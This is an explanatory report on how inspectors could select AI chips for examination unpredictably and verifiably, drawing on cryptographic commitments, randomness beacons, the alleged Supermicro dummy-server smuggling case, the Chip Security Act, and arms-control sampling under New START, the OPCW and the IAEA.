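# Choosing which AI chips inspectors examine, unpredictably and verifiably

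## What the selection has to achieve

Companies train and run large AI models on accelerators, which are chips designed for that work. A big data centre holds many thousands of them, and the company or state that runs it is the operator. A regulator, a foreign state or an international body may want to know what the operator has done with its chips, for instance whether it carried out a training run that a law or an agreement forbids. To find out, an inspector needs records of how the chips were used. Looking at the building is not enough, because a forbidden run needs the same hardware as a permitted one and differs only in code and data.

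*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that the chips keep such records themselves. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the chip, copy the model weights in memory (the numbers that training adjusts) and store a short fingerprint of them. An inspector would later check the chip's serial number, read the fingerprints, ask the operator for training records that account for them, and look for signs of tampering. The visit matters because an operator with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its software protections, though seldom without damaging the chip. Records could also come from outside the chip, for example from the network taps and sensors that log power draw discussed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

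Examining every chip would take a great many inspectors, and it is unnecessary. A large training run uses many chips, and inspectors can detect it from a revealing record on any one of them. Shavit estimated that for an operator with 100,000 chips, about 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of roughly 10²⁵ operations within a month. For ten million chips worldwide, he estimated about 232,000 inspections a year. That would take about 232 inspectors if each examined a thousand chips a year, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

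This arithmetic assumes a random sample. If the operator knows which chips the inspectors will ask for, it keeps those chips out of the forbidden run or repairs their records, and the 90% falls to zero.

### Four requirements

Suppose the operator has listed *n* chips and the inspector will examine *m* of them. A sound draw then has to satisfy four conditions.

1. The operator cannot predict the choice. Until the draw takes place, nothing the operator knows lets it say of any listed chip that its chance of coming up is other than *m* in *n*.
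2. The operator cannot bias the choice. Whatever it does, whether by numbering the list cleverly, stalling or refusing to answer, every set of *m* listed chips remains equally likely.
3. The inspector cannot bias the choice, in the same sense.
4. Third parties can check afterwards that neither side biased it. Someone who was not in the room, and who trusts neither the operator nor the inspector, can establish this from published records.

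The public check covers bias but not prediction, because no record can prove that a secret did not leak. The parties can instead arrange the selection so that no secret exists until it is too late for the operator to prepare.

Election auditors have much the same requirements. Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, in *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, ask that the choice of ballots be unpredictable, verifiable, simple and cheap enough to carry out. They also distinguish verifying a selection from watching it, since a crowd can watch an official roll dice and still miss a sleight of hand. *SoK*, Raikwar and Gligoroski's (2022) survey of protocols for producing public random numbers, lists availability alongside unpredictability, resistance to bias and public verifiability. Availability means that the number arrives when it is due. It also affects bias, since a side that can stall a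 draw it dislikes can steer the result.

An example with ten chips shows how a selection can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. Suppose the chips are numbered 1 to 10, the inspector examines one, and chips 3 and 8 took part in a forbidden run. A fair draw catches the operator one time in five.

If the inspector picks a chip privately and announces it on arrival, the operator can neither foresee nor influence the choice. But the inspector may have picked chip 8 because of a tip, or because a competitor's model runs on it, and can't prove otherwise. If the inspector follows a published rota (chip 1 in January, chip 2 in February), anyone can confirm that the inspector kept to it, but the operator can remove any evidence from chip 3 before March. If the operator instead rolls a ten-sided die in its own office and reports the result, it can re-roll in secret. Suppose it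 wants to keep chips 3 and 8 from being inspected. Re-rolling once whenever either number comes up cuts the chance that one of them is selected from one in five to one in 25.

The last digit of tonight's public lottery could instead decide which chip is inspected, with 0 standing for chip 10. Neither side controls the lottery, and anyone can look up the result. But if the operator numbers its chips tomorrow morning, it can give a harmless chip the winning number, so it controls the choice even though the digit is random. If it publishes the numbering this afternoon, before the draw, all four conditions hold, as long as the lottery is honest.

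Inspectors want a draw that the operator cannot influence, and the operator has reason to want proof that the draw was random. *Unpredictable Sampling*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example of why the inspected side needs this proof. A shipment of fruit reaches a foreign port. The local government tests one crate, finds a dangerous pest and stops the unloading. The fruit rots, and a temporary embargo follows. Later tests find no other infected fruit, and the government admits that an anonymous caller had told it which crate to test. According to NIST, similar cases have happened.

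The harm came from treating a tip-off as a random test. If only one of 500 crates were infected, a random test of one crate would have a 1 in 500 chance of finding it, so a random hit is strong evidence that the pest is widespread. A hit on a crate that a caller named is evidence about that crate, and perhaps about the caller. The same applies to AI chips, because a rival's agent could run a forbidden job on one chip among 100,000 and then call the inspector. Inspectors may have good reason to follow up tips, and they can still do so when random selections come with proof of randomness. The proof lets everyone tell the two kinds of inspection apart and weigh the findings accordingly.

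Verifiable selection also protects the inspector from suspicion. Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, described a method by which an internet standards body draws committee members from a pool of volunteers, and gave protecting the person who runs the draw from suspicion as a reason for it. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* notes that auditors cannot bias the selection or be accused of biasing it, and that the people they audit cannot learn it early or be accused of having done so.

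### The cryptographic tools

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. NIST's *Hash function* defines it as a function for which it is computationally infeasible to find an input that produces a given output, or to find two inputs with the same output. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns the character 7 into a string that begins 7902699b, and the character 8 into one that begins 2c624232. Anyone with a computer can reproduce these results.

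Those two hashes hide very little. An outsider who sees 7902699b and knows that it stands for a number from 1 to 10 can hash all ten numbers and find the match. A salt prevents this. It is a long random number that the owner of the secret joins to the data before hashing. If the input is 7 joined to a salt of 70 or more digits, the outsider can't find the match by trying ten chip numbers without knowing the salt. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a protocol that lets the holder of a private dataset prove that it disclosed a random sample, and the protocol uses a fresh 32-byte salt for every item.

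Publishing a salted hash of a value is a commitment, which fixes the value while keeping it hidden. Suppose an inspector chooses chip 7 on Monday and publishes the hash of 7 and a salt. On Friday the inspector reveals both, and everyone can recompute the hash to check that the choice did not change during the week. The hash doesn't show that 7 was chosen at random, since the inspector may have chosen it because of a tip on Sunday, so the randomness has to come from somewhere else. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, suggest using commitments in arms control by having a state commit to a list of empty missile silos and reveal only the entries that a random number selects.

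For a long list, a Merkle tree reduces all the entries to one published value. With four chips, the operator first hashes each salted entry. It then hashes the results for chips 1 and 2 together, does the same for chips 3 and 4, and hashes these two joint hashes into a top value, which it publishes. To prove later that chip 3 was on the list, the operator reveals that entry with its salt, the hash for chip 4, and the joint hash for chips 1 and 2. Anyone can then rebuild the top value, while the other three entries stay hidden. The proof takes two extra hashes for four chips and only 17 for 100,000.

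The seed is the random number that a computer uses to work out the whole selection. If the rule is "divide by ten, take the remainder, add one", everyone who applies it to a seed of 4,827 gets chip 8. A larger sample needs more than one number. Calandrino and colleagues describe generators that expand a short seed into a long sequence, which people can't predict without the seed but can reproduce once they have it.

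### The steps of a draw

Eastlake's procedure and NIST's generic recipe have the same essential steps: publish the rule, wait for a random number that did not exist when the rule was published, then compute the selection. For accelerators, the steps are as follows.

1. The operator and the inspector publish the rule: which chips are eligible, how many the inspector will examine, which random number will count and at what time it will appear, how to turn it into positions on the list, and what happens if any of this fails.
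2. The operator closes and numbers the declared list of its chips and publishes a commitment to it.
3. The random number appears, from a source that neither side controls. One candidate is a randomness beacon, such as the one on which NIST posts 512 fresh bits every 60 seconds.
4. Both sides compute the seed *Z* = Hash(*S* ‖ *R*), where *S* is the published rule with the list commitment, *R* is the random number and ‖ means "joined to". From *Z* they compute the positions on the list.
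5. The operator opens the entries at those positions, and the parties publish the serial numbers.
6. The inspector examines those chips, leaving the operator as little time as possible after it learns which they are.
7. The parties publish the full record. Outsiders repeat the computation and raise any complaint before a fixed deadline.

The list must be fixed before the random number is generated, and this is the step people are most likely to get wrong. Calandrino and colleagues insist that officials generate the seed only after all results are beyond change. Eastlake wants the numbering of the pool frozen even if some names on it turn out to be ineligible, in which case the draw skips them. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) uses the same order in a design for pooled AI computing. The random value that selects jobs for audit comes out only after the deadline for logging them, so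 the network's manager cannot quietly choose whom to audit.

A commitment to a list of serial numbers fixes which chips exist but not the records on them, whereas election officials can commit to the tallies themselves before the draw. Shavit's design allows for a remedy, in which each chip sends its fingerprints, as it makes them, to a server the inspector trusts. Without a safeguard like this, the operator could alter the records between steps 5 and 6.

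The draw also cannot select anything missing from the list, such as an unlisted data centre, however good the random number is. Karamuk and colleagues say that their guarantees concern the committed items, and that other procedures must establish whether anything is missing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges the same limit for every check on declared chips.

### Who might cheat

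Shavit models the operator as a "covert adversary", one that will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant. Such an operator can leave chips off the list or stage hardware for the visit. US prosecutors allege in the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that a group of exporters staged dummy servers in this way. The operator can also grind, which means trying many permitted inputs in private and submitting the one with the best outcome. Reordering the list or changing one salt produces a new commitment, and therefore a new selection. For 1,000 items, ten of them bad, and a 10% sample, Karamuk and colleagues calculate that a cheating operator escapes with probability 0.35 on a single attempt, and 0.88 if it can make five attempts and show only the best. An operator can also withhold an unwelcome result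 by blaming a technical failure and asking for another draw. Finally, several operators can split one forbidden run so that each has few implicated chips. Shavit proposes treating them all as a single large operator, which requires many more inspections.

An inspector might want to examine a particular chip because of an undisclosed tip, to obtain the commercial secrets on it, or to embarrass a foreign company. The inspector can steer the selection towards that chip wherever the rule leaves room for judgement. For example, if the inspector decides whether a draw was faulty and needs repeating, it can repeat draws until the chip it wants comes up.

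The third threat is the supplier of the random number. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) points out that the owner of a simple beacon, or anyone who breaks into its machine, can influence or predict the numbers. A supplier acting alone has little reason to care about a data centre, but one working with either side is the most dangerous of the three, because the published record will look perfect.

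If the supplier of the random number colludes with the operator, it only has to pass on the number early. The operator can then prepare the chips that will be selected, and every later check will succeed because none of them tests whether the operator knew the number in advance. NIST suggests mixing in a secret value that someone committed to beforehand, so that even the beacon cannot predict the seed, but the holder of that secret could then withhold it. If the supplier colludes with the inspector, it can try out numbers until one selects the chip they want to examine. If a draw takes 771 chips out of 100,000, that needs about 130 tries on average, which a computer can do in a moment. The chip they targeted would then come with a public certificate that it was chosen at random.

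The operator and the inspector may also collude against the other parties to an agreement, as a national regulator and a favoured domestic company might. They could choose a harmless set of chips and then stage a draw that selects it. Using a random number that outsiders produce on a schedule published in advance makes this much harder, though the pair could still agree on a false list. If the outsiders collude with them too, no procedure helps. The draw therefore needs what Calandrino and colleagues call robustness, which means that several people contribute to the random number and one honest contributor is enough to make it fair.

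## How AI chips are chosen for inspection now, and what has been proposed

Inspectors already check AI chips, but for a narrower purpose than finding out how they were used. The United States requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to China, and Commerce Department officials visit foreign buyers to see whether the chips are still there. Server makers audit their customers for the same reason. In a case now before a New York court, prosecutors allege that a group of exporters prepared for both kinds of inspection.

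### The dummy servers

In March 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three people associated with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a US company that builds servers around Nvidia's AI chips. They are Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Steven Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, an outside broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. This company, which the indictment calls Company-1, allegedly posed as the final user, had the servers repacked in unmarked boxes, and sent large numbers of them on to China.

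Supermicro's compliance staff became wary as orders increased, so they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. The defendants allegedly responded by filling Company-1's storage sites with thousands of dummy servers, nonworking replicas of the real servers, which had already left for China. The group allegedly put some of the dummies in a rented warehouse for a company audit in August 2025 and reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing the dummies before that inspection. They unboxed the dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked them in the manufacturer's boxes.

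The indictment also alleges that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, worked with Company-1's executives to manage access during audits, and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would seem to have room for everything it was buying. KEYT, a California broadcaster, reports an allegation that Sun supplied photographs and videos of the dummies while one auditor was elsewhere, being entertained at Company-1's expense.

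These remain allegations, and only Sun has admitted guilt, pleading guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial should begin in March 2027, four months later than planned (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). Supermicro, which is not a defendant, said in August that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the scheme.

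### What an unpredictable choice would have changed

On the facts alleged, choosing boxes at random would have added little. If every box in a warehouse holds a dummy, inspectors will find one whichever box they open, and the outcome depends on whether they can tell it from a server. An inspector who only reads the stickers will pass a dummy that plugging it in would expose. A more demanding examination would therefore have helped more than random selection. So would an unannounced visit, because people need to know where inspectors are going and roughly when to fill a warehouse with dummies. The Justice Department did not say in its announcement how much notice Company-1 had or how the auditors and officials decided what to look at.

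Random choice matters much more when a buyer has diverted only part of its stock. Suppose a buyer should have 1,000 servers but has sold 100 of them, and an inspector will examine 20.

- If the inspector sends the 20 serial numbers a week ahead, the buyer can put those numbers on 20 of its working servers. It passes for certain, even if the inspector switches on every one.
- If the inspector draws the 20 numbers at random on arrival and the buyer has no time to move stickers, the chance that at least one belongs to a missing server is about 88%.
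- If the buyer has sold all 1,000 and put dummies in their place, both methods lead the inspector to 20 dummies.

A serial number on a sticker proves only that somebody put that number on that box. Someone with time to relabel can pass off a small stock of dummies as any servers on the list. A random draw of serial numbers therefore works only if the inspector can tie each number to a particular piece of hardware, for example by reading an identifier that the manufacturer built into the chip.

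No method of selecting chips would have helped when the auditor did not visit, and an auditor who accepts photographs lets the inspected company choose what to show. Publishing the serial numbers drawn for inspection would have made the lapse easier to find later, because the file should have contained a result for each one and a supervisor could have asked for any that were missing.

Investigators who review paperwork face the same problem. Gerut reports that a Supermicro board member examined 11 export transactions in 2024 and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around export controls. According to the dates in court records, the alleged smuggling was under way at the time. If one in ten transactions had been bad, a random sample of 11 would have missed all the bad ones about 31% of the time, so a clean result would have been some evidence, though weak. Nobody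 can calculate that probability if the reviewer chose the 11 in some other way or somebody suggested them. The 2026 investigation covered the transactions in the indictment and "a selection of other customers", and the same doubt applies to how those customers were chosen.

### How US officials choose whom to check

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the export rules on chips. Its end-use checks include visits before it grants a licence and visits after delivery, called post-shipment verifications, such as the December 2025 inspection. The bureau mainly directs these checks at transactions that look risky. The State Department runs a similar programme for arms exports, called Blue Lantern. According to its annual reports to Congress, officials look for the transactions most at risk of diversion rather than selecting cases at random.

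This is a sensible way to use a small staff. A little-known company that suddenly orders billions of dollars' worth of servers deserves a visit more than a typical buyer, and a purely random draw might have taken years to reach Company-1. But targeted checks can't show how common diversion is, and they are fairly unlikely to catch a buyer whose paperwork looks in order. A buyer that suspects it was chosen for political reasons also can't check, because officials usually keep their reasons confidential.

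Targeting also determines only which buyer officials visit. In a warehouse with several thousand servers, they must still decide which ones to open, and they could choose at random even if they came because of a tip.

American officials can't easily carry out these checks without notice, because they need the host government's cooperation to inspect a company abroad. Under a policy the bureau adopted in October 2022, a foreign government can delay a requested check for 60 days before the bureau starts to put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes further purchases harder. A buyer that hears of the request on the first day could have two months to prepare. Keeping the serial numbers secret until the officials arrive would reduce that advantage without requiring a surprise visit.

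### The Chip Security Act

Congress has come close to requiring checks on exported AI chips, though the checks would not have to be random. The Chip Security Act would make exporters protect advanced chips with a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether somebody has diverted them. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms.

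The Chip Security Act's wording on audits has changed little. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved site. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 has the same phrase, which Rehman quotes and criticises in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Rehman says she has no legal training, but the text supports her two main points about audits. Periodic audits need not be random, so an audit every June would fit the wording. Audits are also only one of several options, and the Commerce Department could choose another.

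The phrase also doesn't specify which chips an auditor should examine. An auditor taking an inventory doesn't have to choose, because the inventory covers everything. But counting several thousand servers in a day or two means reading labels, and the dummy servers had labels too. An auditor who wants to open servers and test them has time for only a few, so somebody has to choose which. The phrase allows the department to require a random draw in its regulations but doesn't oblige it to.

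The department may decide to rely on location signals instead. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) calls this the toughest option in the bill. Each chip would signal its location, so the department could in principle check every chip rather than a sample. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could meet them. Even a perfect tracker would not show what an operator has computed on a chip.

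The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. It is one of three chip bills that congressional leaders want to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The last senator whose approval the leaders needed gave it on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), and the final text was due within days. Under the March version, the department would have up to a year after enactment to require the first mechanisms, so the rules on audits might not appear until late 2027.

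### What researchers have proposed

Most later thinking about sampling AI chips comes from Shavit's 2023 scheme. The scheme samples individual chips, whereas export checks select buyers or shipments. The inspector examines the sampled chips at the data centre or at a neutral place.

If inspectors examine the chips at the data centre, the operator controls the building, the power supply and the staff who fetch the chips. A neutral laboratory gives the inspector better instruments and keeps visitors away from the operator's other machines, but somebody has to remove the chips from their racks and take them there. By then the operator knows which chips were chosen, and could tamper with them on the way unless the inspector seals them first.

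Shavit does not give a procedure for an operator to confirm that the inspector drew the sample at random. That omission is reasonable in a paper about whether monitoring could work at all, but a government that wanted to adopt the scheme would have to add such a procedure.

Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed a registry of AI chips, backed by random end-use checks, in a 2023 working paper on chip smuggling for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The registry would give inspectors a single list to draw from, which they now lack. Without one, officials can sample only what a buyer shows them. The Chip Security Act contains the beginnings of such a list. Rehman points to a clause that allows, but does not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip.

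Grunewald and Fist's 2025 update, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, gives a median estimate of 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024. If a registry listed a million chips and that many were missing, officials who checked in person on 20 chips drawn at random from the whole list would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

However, officials might have to visit 20 sites to examine 20 chips drawn at random. Picking one site at random and drawing all 20 chips there would be cheaper, but smugglers tend to empty whole warehouses. If all sites were the same size, and 14% had lost all their chips while the rest had lost none, the chance of discovery would fall to 14%, however many chips officials examined at the chosen site. "Random checks" could describe either plan, so a rule has to state whether officials draw chips, sites or buyers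 at random.

A registry also doesn't determine who draws the chips for inspection. If the inspecting agency also picks the chips in private, a buyer has no more protection against hidden targeting than it has now. That may be acceptable when a government enforces its own export rules, since it can openly target whomever it likes. It is a bigger problem in an agreement between rival states, where each side will suspect the other of using inspections to spy.

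Work on such agreements has partly moved from opening chips to monitoring them. The 2025 report *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six approaches. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If a device records the work of every chip, inspectors no longer have to choose which chips to open. They still have to choose which parts of the record to check, because repeating all of a data centre's computations would take about as much hardware as the data centre itself.

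The four requirements for a sound draw also apply to these records, because an operator that knew which hours the inspectors would check could run its forbidden work during other hours. An Oxford paper on monitoring the traffic inside a cluster addresses this with a coin-flip device that lets the two sides make the choice together.

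## How arms control inspectors choose what to examine

Arms control inspectors have made similar choices for decades. Under START and New START, the US-Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors could choose any missile to examine. A computer program selects ordinary chemical factories for inspection at random, using agreed weights. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check that states don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, draw items at random from the plant's own list. Researchers at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, have described how inspectors can choose their measuring equipment at random.

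| Practice | Who chooses | From what list | Notice | Evidence of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START | Inspecting country, freely | Database that both countries updated twice a year | Team named the site after landing and the missile at the base | None, since the choice was free |
| Chemical plants | Software with published weights | Plants that countries declare each year | At least 120 hours | Yearly statistics |
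| IAEA | Inspectors, using random numbers | Operator's itemised inventory or daily filings | A week, a day or none for the visit; items chosen on the spot | None that the operator can check |
| Measuring equipment | Inspectors, at random | Copies that the host presents | None | Depends on how the two sides draw |

### Free choice under START and New START

START expired on 5 December 2009 after 15 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. Its replacement, New START, took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads on the missiles inside them, so inspectors had to check the warheads in person. They would have to check AI chips in person too.

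Twice a year, each side sent the other a database of its missiles, launchers and bombers, and reported changes in between. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* required the owner to put a unique identifier on every missile and heavy bomber and never change it. The owner repeated a missile's identifier on its canister, if it had one, and on or near its launcher if the missile was deployed.

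An inspection of a missile base then narrowed the choice in stages.

1. The inspecting side announced that a team was coming, at least 32 hours before it landed, but did not name the site.
2. Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the site.
3. Within another hour, the hosts had to stop moving missiles and launchers away from it.
4. The hosts took the team there. When a team went straight from one inspection to the next, the annex allowed them 24 hours to do so.
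5. At the base, the hosts stated how many warheads each deployed missile carried. Only then did the team pick the missile it wanted to check.

The hosts therefore had to declare how many warheads each missile carried before they knew which one the inspectors would examine. To hide an extra warhead, they had to lie about a particular missile and hope that the inspectors chose another.

The team also had to confirm that it was at the right silo. The hosts supplied a satellite receiver, and its reading had to match the silo's declared position to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, or about 370 metres from north to south. In case someone had tampered with the receiver, the two sides first tested it at two of four agreed reference points, one chosen by the hosts and the other by the inspectors.

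The inspecting side chose which missile to examine, without drawing lots. START's rules mentioned random selection in one case. After an exercise that dispersed mobile missiles from their bases, the inspecting side could select up to 40% of the bases at random, but it still made the selection itself.

This arrangement suited both governments, partly because each had its own intelligence. Suppose one side has 400 deployed missiles and puts extra warheads on ten of them. Ten inspections, each of one missile chosen at random, would have about a 23% chance of finding a violation. An inspecting side with a good satellite image or a reliable informant could do far better by choosing the missiles itself. Inspections were also only one part of the system. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016) lists them alongside satellites and other intelligence, the shared database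 and the notifications, and describes their purpose as confirming what the sides had already told each other.

The inspected side could not complain of hidden targeting, because the treaty openly allowed targeting. A quota of 18 inspections a year limited the nuisance, and both sides had the same rights, so a country that abused its inspections could expect the same treatment in return. This symmetry mattered a good deal. Both sides suspended inspections in March 2020 because of Covid-19, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let American inspectors return, complaining that visa and flight restrictions were keeping its own inspectors out of the United States. Its stated complaint was about unequal access, not about how the Americans chose missiles.

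Inspections never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months ended, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the limits and Washington had declined (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September a Kremlin spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains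 Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but this falls far short of letting inspectors into each other's missile bases. New START therefore remains a precedent for how to choose what to inspect, though it is no longer in force.

### Weighted random choice of chemical plants

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit civilian factories. The largest group of these is "other chemical production facilities", which make organic chemicals that are not on the convention's control lists. Some of these factories could be converted to make weapons ingredients. For 2015, the OPCW had 4,278 such sites to choose from and a budget for 169 inspections, according to *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015). The average site therefore had about a 4% chance of being inspected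 that year.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires random selection among the plants covered by Part IX of its Verification Annex. *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Sengupta and Hassan, 2018) quotes the three factors that Part IX says should weight the draw: a fair geographical spread, what the OPCW's staff know about each plant, and proposals by member states. Part IX doesn't specify how to combine them.

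The OPCW has changed how it selects sites for these inspections several times. When the inspections began in 2000, its program chose a country first and then a site within that country. From 2002 to 2007 every country was equally likely to be chosen first, so a country's only site was far more likely to be selected than any one site in a country with hundreds. Since 2008 the program has chosen sites in a single step, and a country with more sites is more likely to have one chosen. A revision in 2012 directed more inspections towards the plants that seemed most relevant to chemical weapons.

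The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) sets out the revised method in full. Each site first gets a relevance score:

A15 = *N*^1.5 × *M* × *G* × *P* × *A*

- *N* is the number of relevant plants on the site.
- *M* is 3 if the site makes between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes a year, and 1 if it makes less or more.
- *G* is 1, 3 or 7, depending on the type of product.
- *P* is 7 if any plant makes chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, and 1 otherwise.
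- *A* is the number of years since the last inspection divided by ten, or 1 if the site has had none in the past ten years.

For example, a site might have four plants, one of which makes phosphorus compounds. If it produces 5,000 tonnes a year in the highest-rated product group and has never been inspected, its score is 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1 = 1,176. If inspectors had visited two years earlier, the score would be about 235. A small site with one plant and a harmless product might score 1.

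The program then sorts each country's uninspected sites into three pools. The top third by score goes into pool A, the middle third into pool B and the rest into pool C. Previously inspected sites go into a separate pool. After setting aside some visits for repeat inspections, the OPCW draws 85% of the remainder from pool A, 10% from pool B and 5% from pool C. Because some visits go to pool C, operators of even the lowest-scoring sites can't rule out an inspection.

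Within a pool, half of a site's chance of inspection depends on geography and half on relevance. For the geographical half, a country with *n* sites in the pool gets 1 + ½√*n* points, and its sites share the resulting chance equally. A country with one site gets 1.5 points, and a country with 100 gets 6. On this half of the calculation, the country with 100 sites receives only four times as many inspections, and each of its sites is 25 times less likely to be chosen. The relevance half uses the same formula, with the sum of the relevance scores of the country's sites in place of *n*, and each site's share is proportional to its score.

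This detail has had less effect than one might expect. The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) found that sites scoring 100 or more made up 22% of the sites it could inspect and 40% of the inspections planned for 2022. The method therefore favoured relevant plants, but almost entirely through the pools. Within a pool, the score hardly mattered. In pool A, sites scoring under 10 made up 14% of the candidates and 25% of the planned inspections, probably because the top third of a country's sites goes into pool A however low their scores are, and the geographical formula favours countries with few sites.

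#### What states objected to

The director-general announced the 2008 formula in May 2007 as an interim measure because member states could not agree. Scoop's *Cablegate*, a leaked US cable from that November, records that Cuba, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, raised concerns about the selection criteria, and that other countries' speeches frequently expressed dissatisfaction with the method. The United States wanted better information about the plants, and in April 2009 it urged members to agree on fuller declarations, according to Scoop's *Statement to the Executive Council Organization*. The 2012 revision avoided that argument by improving the targeting of inspections without requiring states to declare anything more.

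States disagreed most about how far a country's number of plants should count and about how to use states' own proposals for which plants to inspect. Several schemes between 2004 and 2007 would have let states award "nomination points" to particular plants. A nomination could pass on a useful tip, but it could also send inspectors to a competitor's factory. None of the schemes won agreement, and the current method ignores proposals, which is why the OPCW still called it interim in 2023.

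Some members also complained that inspectors returned to the same plants too soon. In 2019 the OPCW changed the method to make this less likely. It was right not to rule out early returns, because a plant that could count on a few years without an inspection after each visit would know when to cheat.

The dispute over countries' shares seems to have mattered more politically than for catching violations. Sengupta and Hassan calculated, for the geographical part alone, how many countries inspectors could expect to catch in at least one violation. In one scenario, the expected number was 0.949 if every country had an equal chance, 0.978 under the 2008 formula and 0.982 under the best possible formula. Nobody can test these figures against experience, because the 521 inspections between 2000 and 2007 found no violations.

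#### Whether anyone can check the draw

A state can calculate its chances from the published formula, but checking that the OPCW followed the formula is harder. According to Gulay and Forman, the staff check the data, run several rounds of simulated selections, study the results and correct the data where necessary. They then freeze the data, and the director-general runs the program for the official selection. This sequence is sensible as long as the official run uses a fresh random number. But neither their presentation nor the 2011 note explains how a state could confirm that there was only one official run, or where its random numbers came from.

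States receive a yearly report with statistics, from which they could detect a large bias but not a small one. In 2022, countries with 105 to 160 sites were due to receive between two and nine inspections each, so a few extra visits to one country would not stand out. An operator who suspects that a single plant is being targeted cannot use the report to check.

The draw also depends on information from the countries being inspected. The OPCW warned in 2011 that a late declaration can keep a site out of the selection, and an inaccurate one can send inspectors to an irrelevant plant. A country could also misstate a plant's output or products to lower the plant's score. An authority that weights AI chips by how suspicious they look would have the same problem if the operator supplied the information.

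Choosing sites long before inspecting them creates another weakness. The OPCW chose sites for 2022 on 5 November 2021, so it had to keep some of those choices secret for more than a year. A leak could have given a plant months to prepare instead of the 120 hours the convention guarantees.

The limits on inspections also make them more predictable. A site can receive at most two a year. A country can receive at most three plus 5% of the number of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20, so a country with 100 sites can have no more than eight. After the eighth inspection, every plant operator in that country knows there will be no more inspections of this kind before January. If selections push a country over its limit, the OPCW reassigns the extra inspections to other countries.

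### IAEA inventories and mailboxes

The IAEA has to account for nuclear material spread over thousands of containers, fuel rods and other items, and it can't measure them all. About once a year, a plant's operator stops moving material, counts everything and gives the inspectors a list with the identity, location and contents of each item. The inspectors group similar items, choose some at random from each group and compare them with the list. They weigh some of the chosen items, measure the radiation from others and send small samples from a few to a laboratory.

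The operator has to declare what each item contains before it knows which items the inspectors will choose or how closely they will examine them. If it has removed uranium from five of 100 containers and the inspectors measure 20 at random, the chance that they choose at least one of the five is about 68%. Varying the measurements also helps, because it is easy to detect that all the uranium is missing from one container, but detecting that a little is missing from many containers takes precise measurement.

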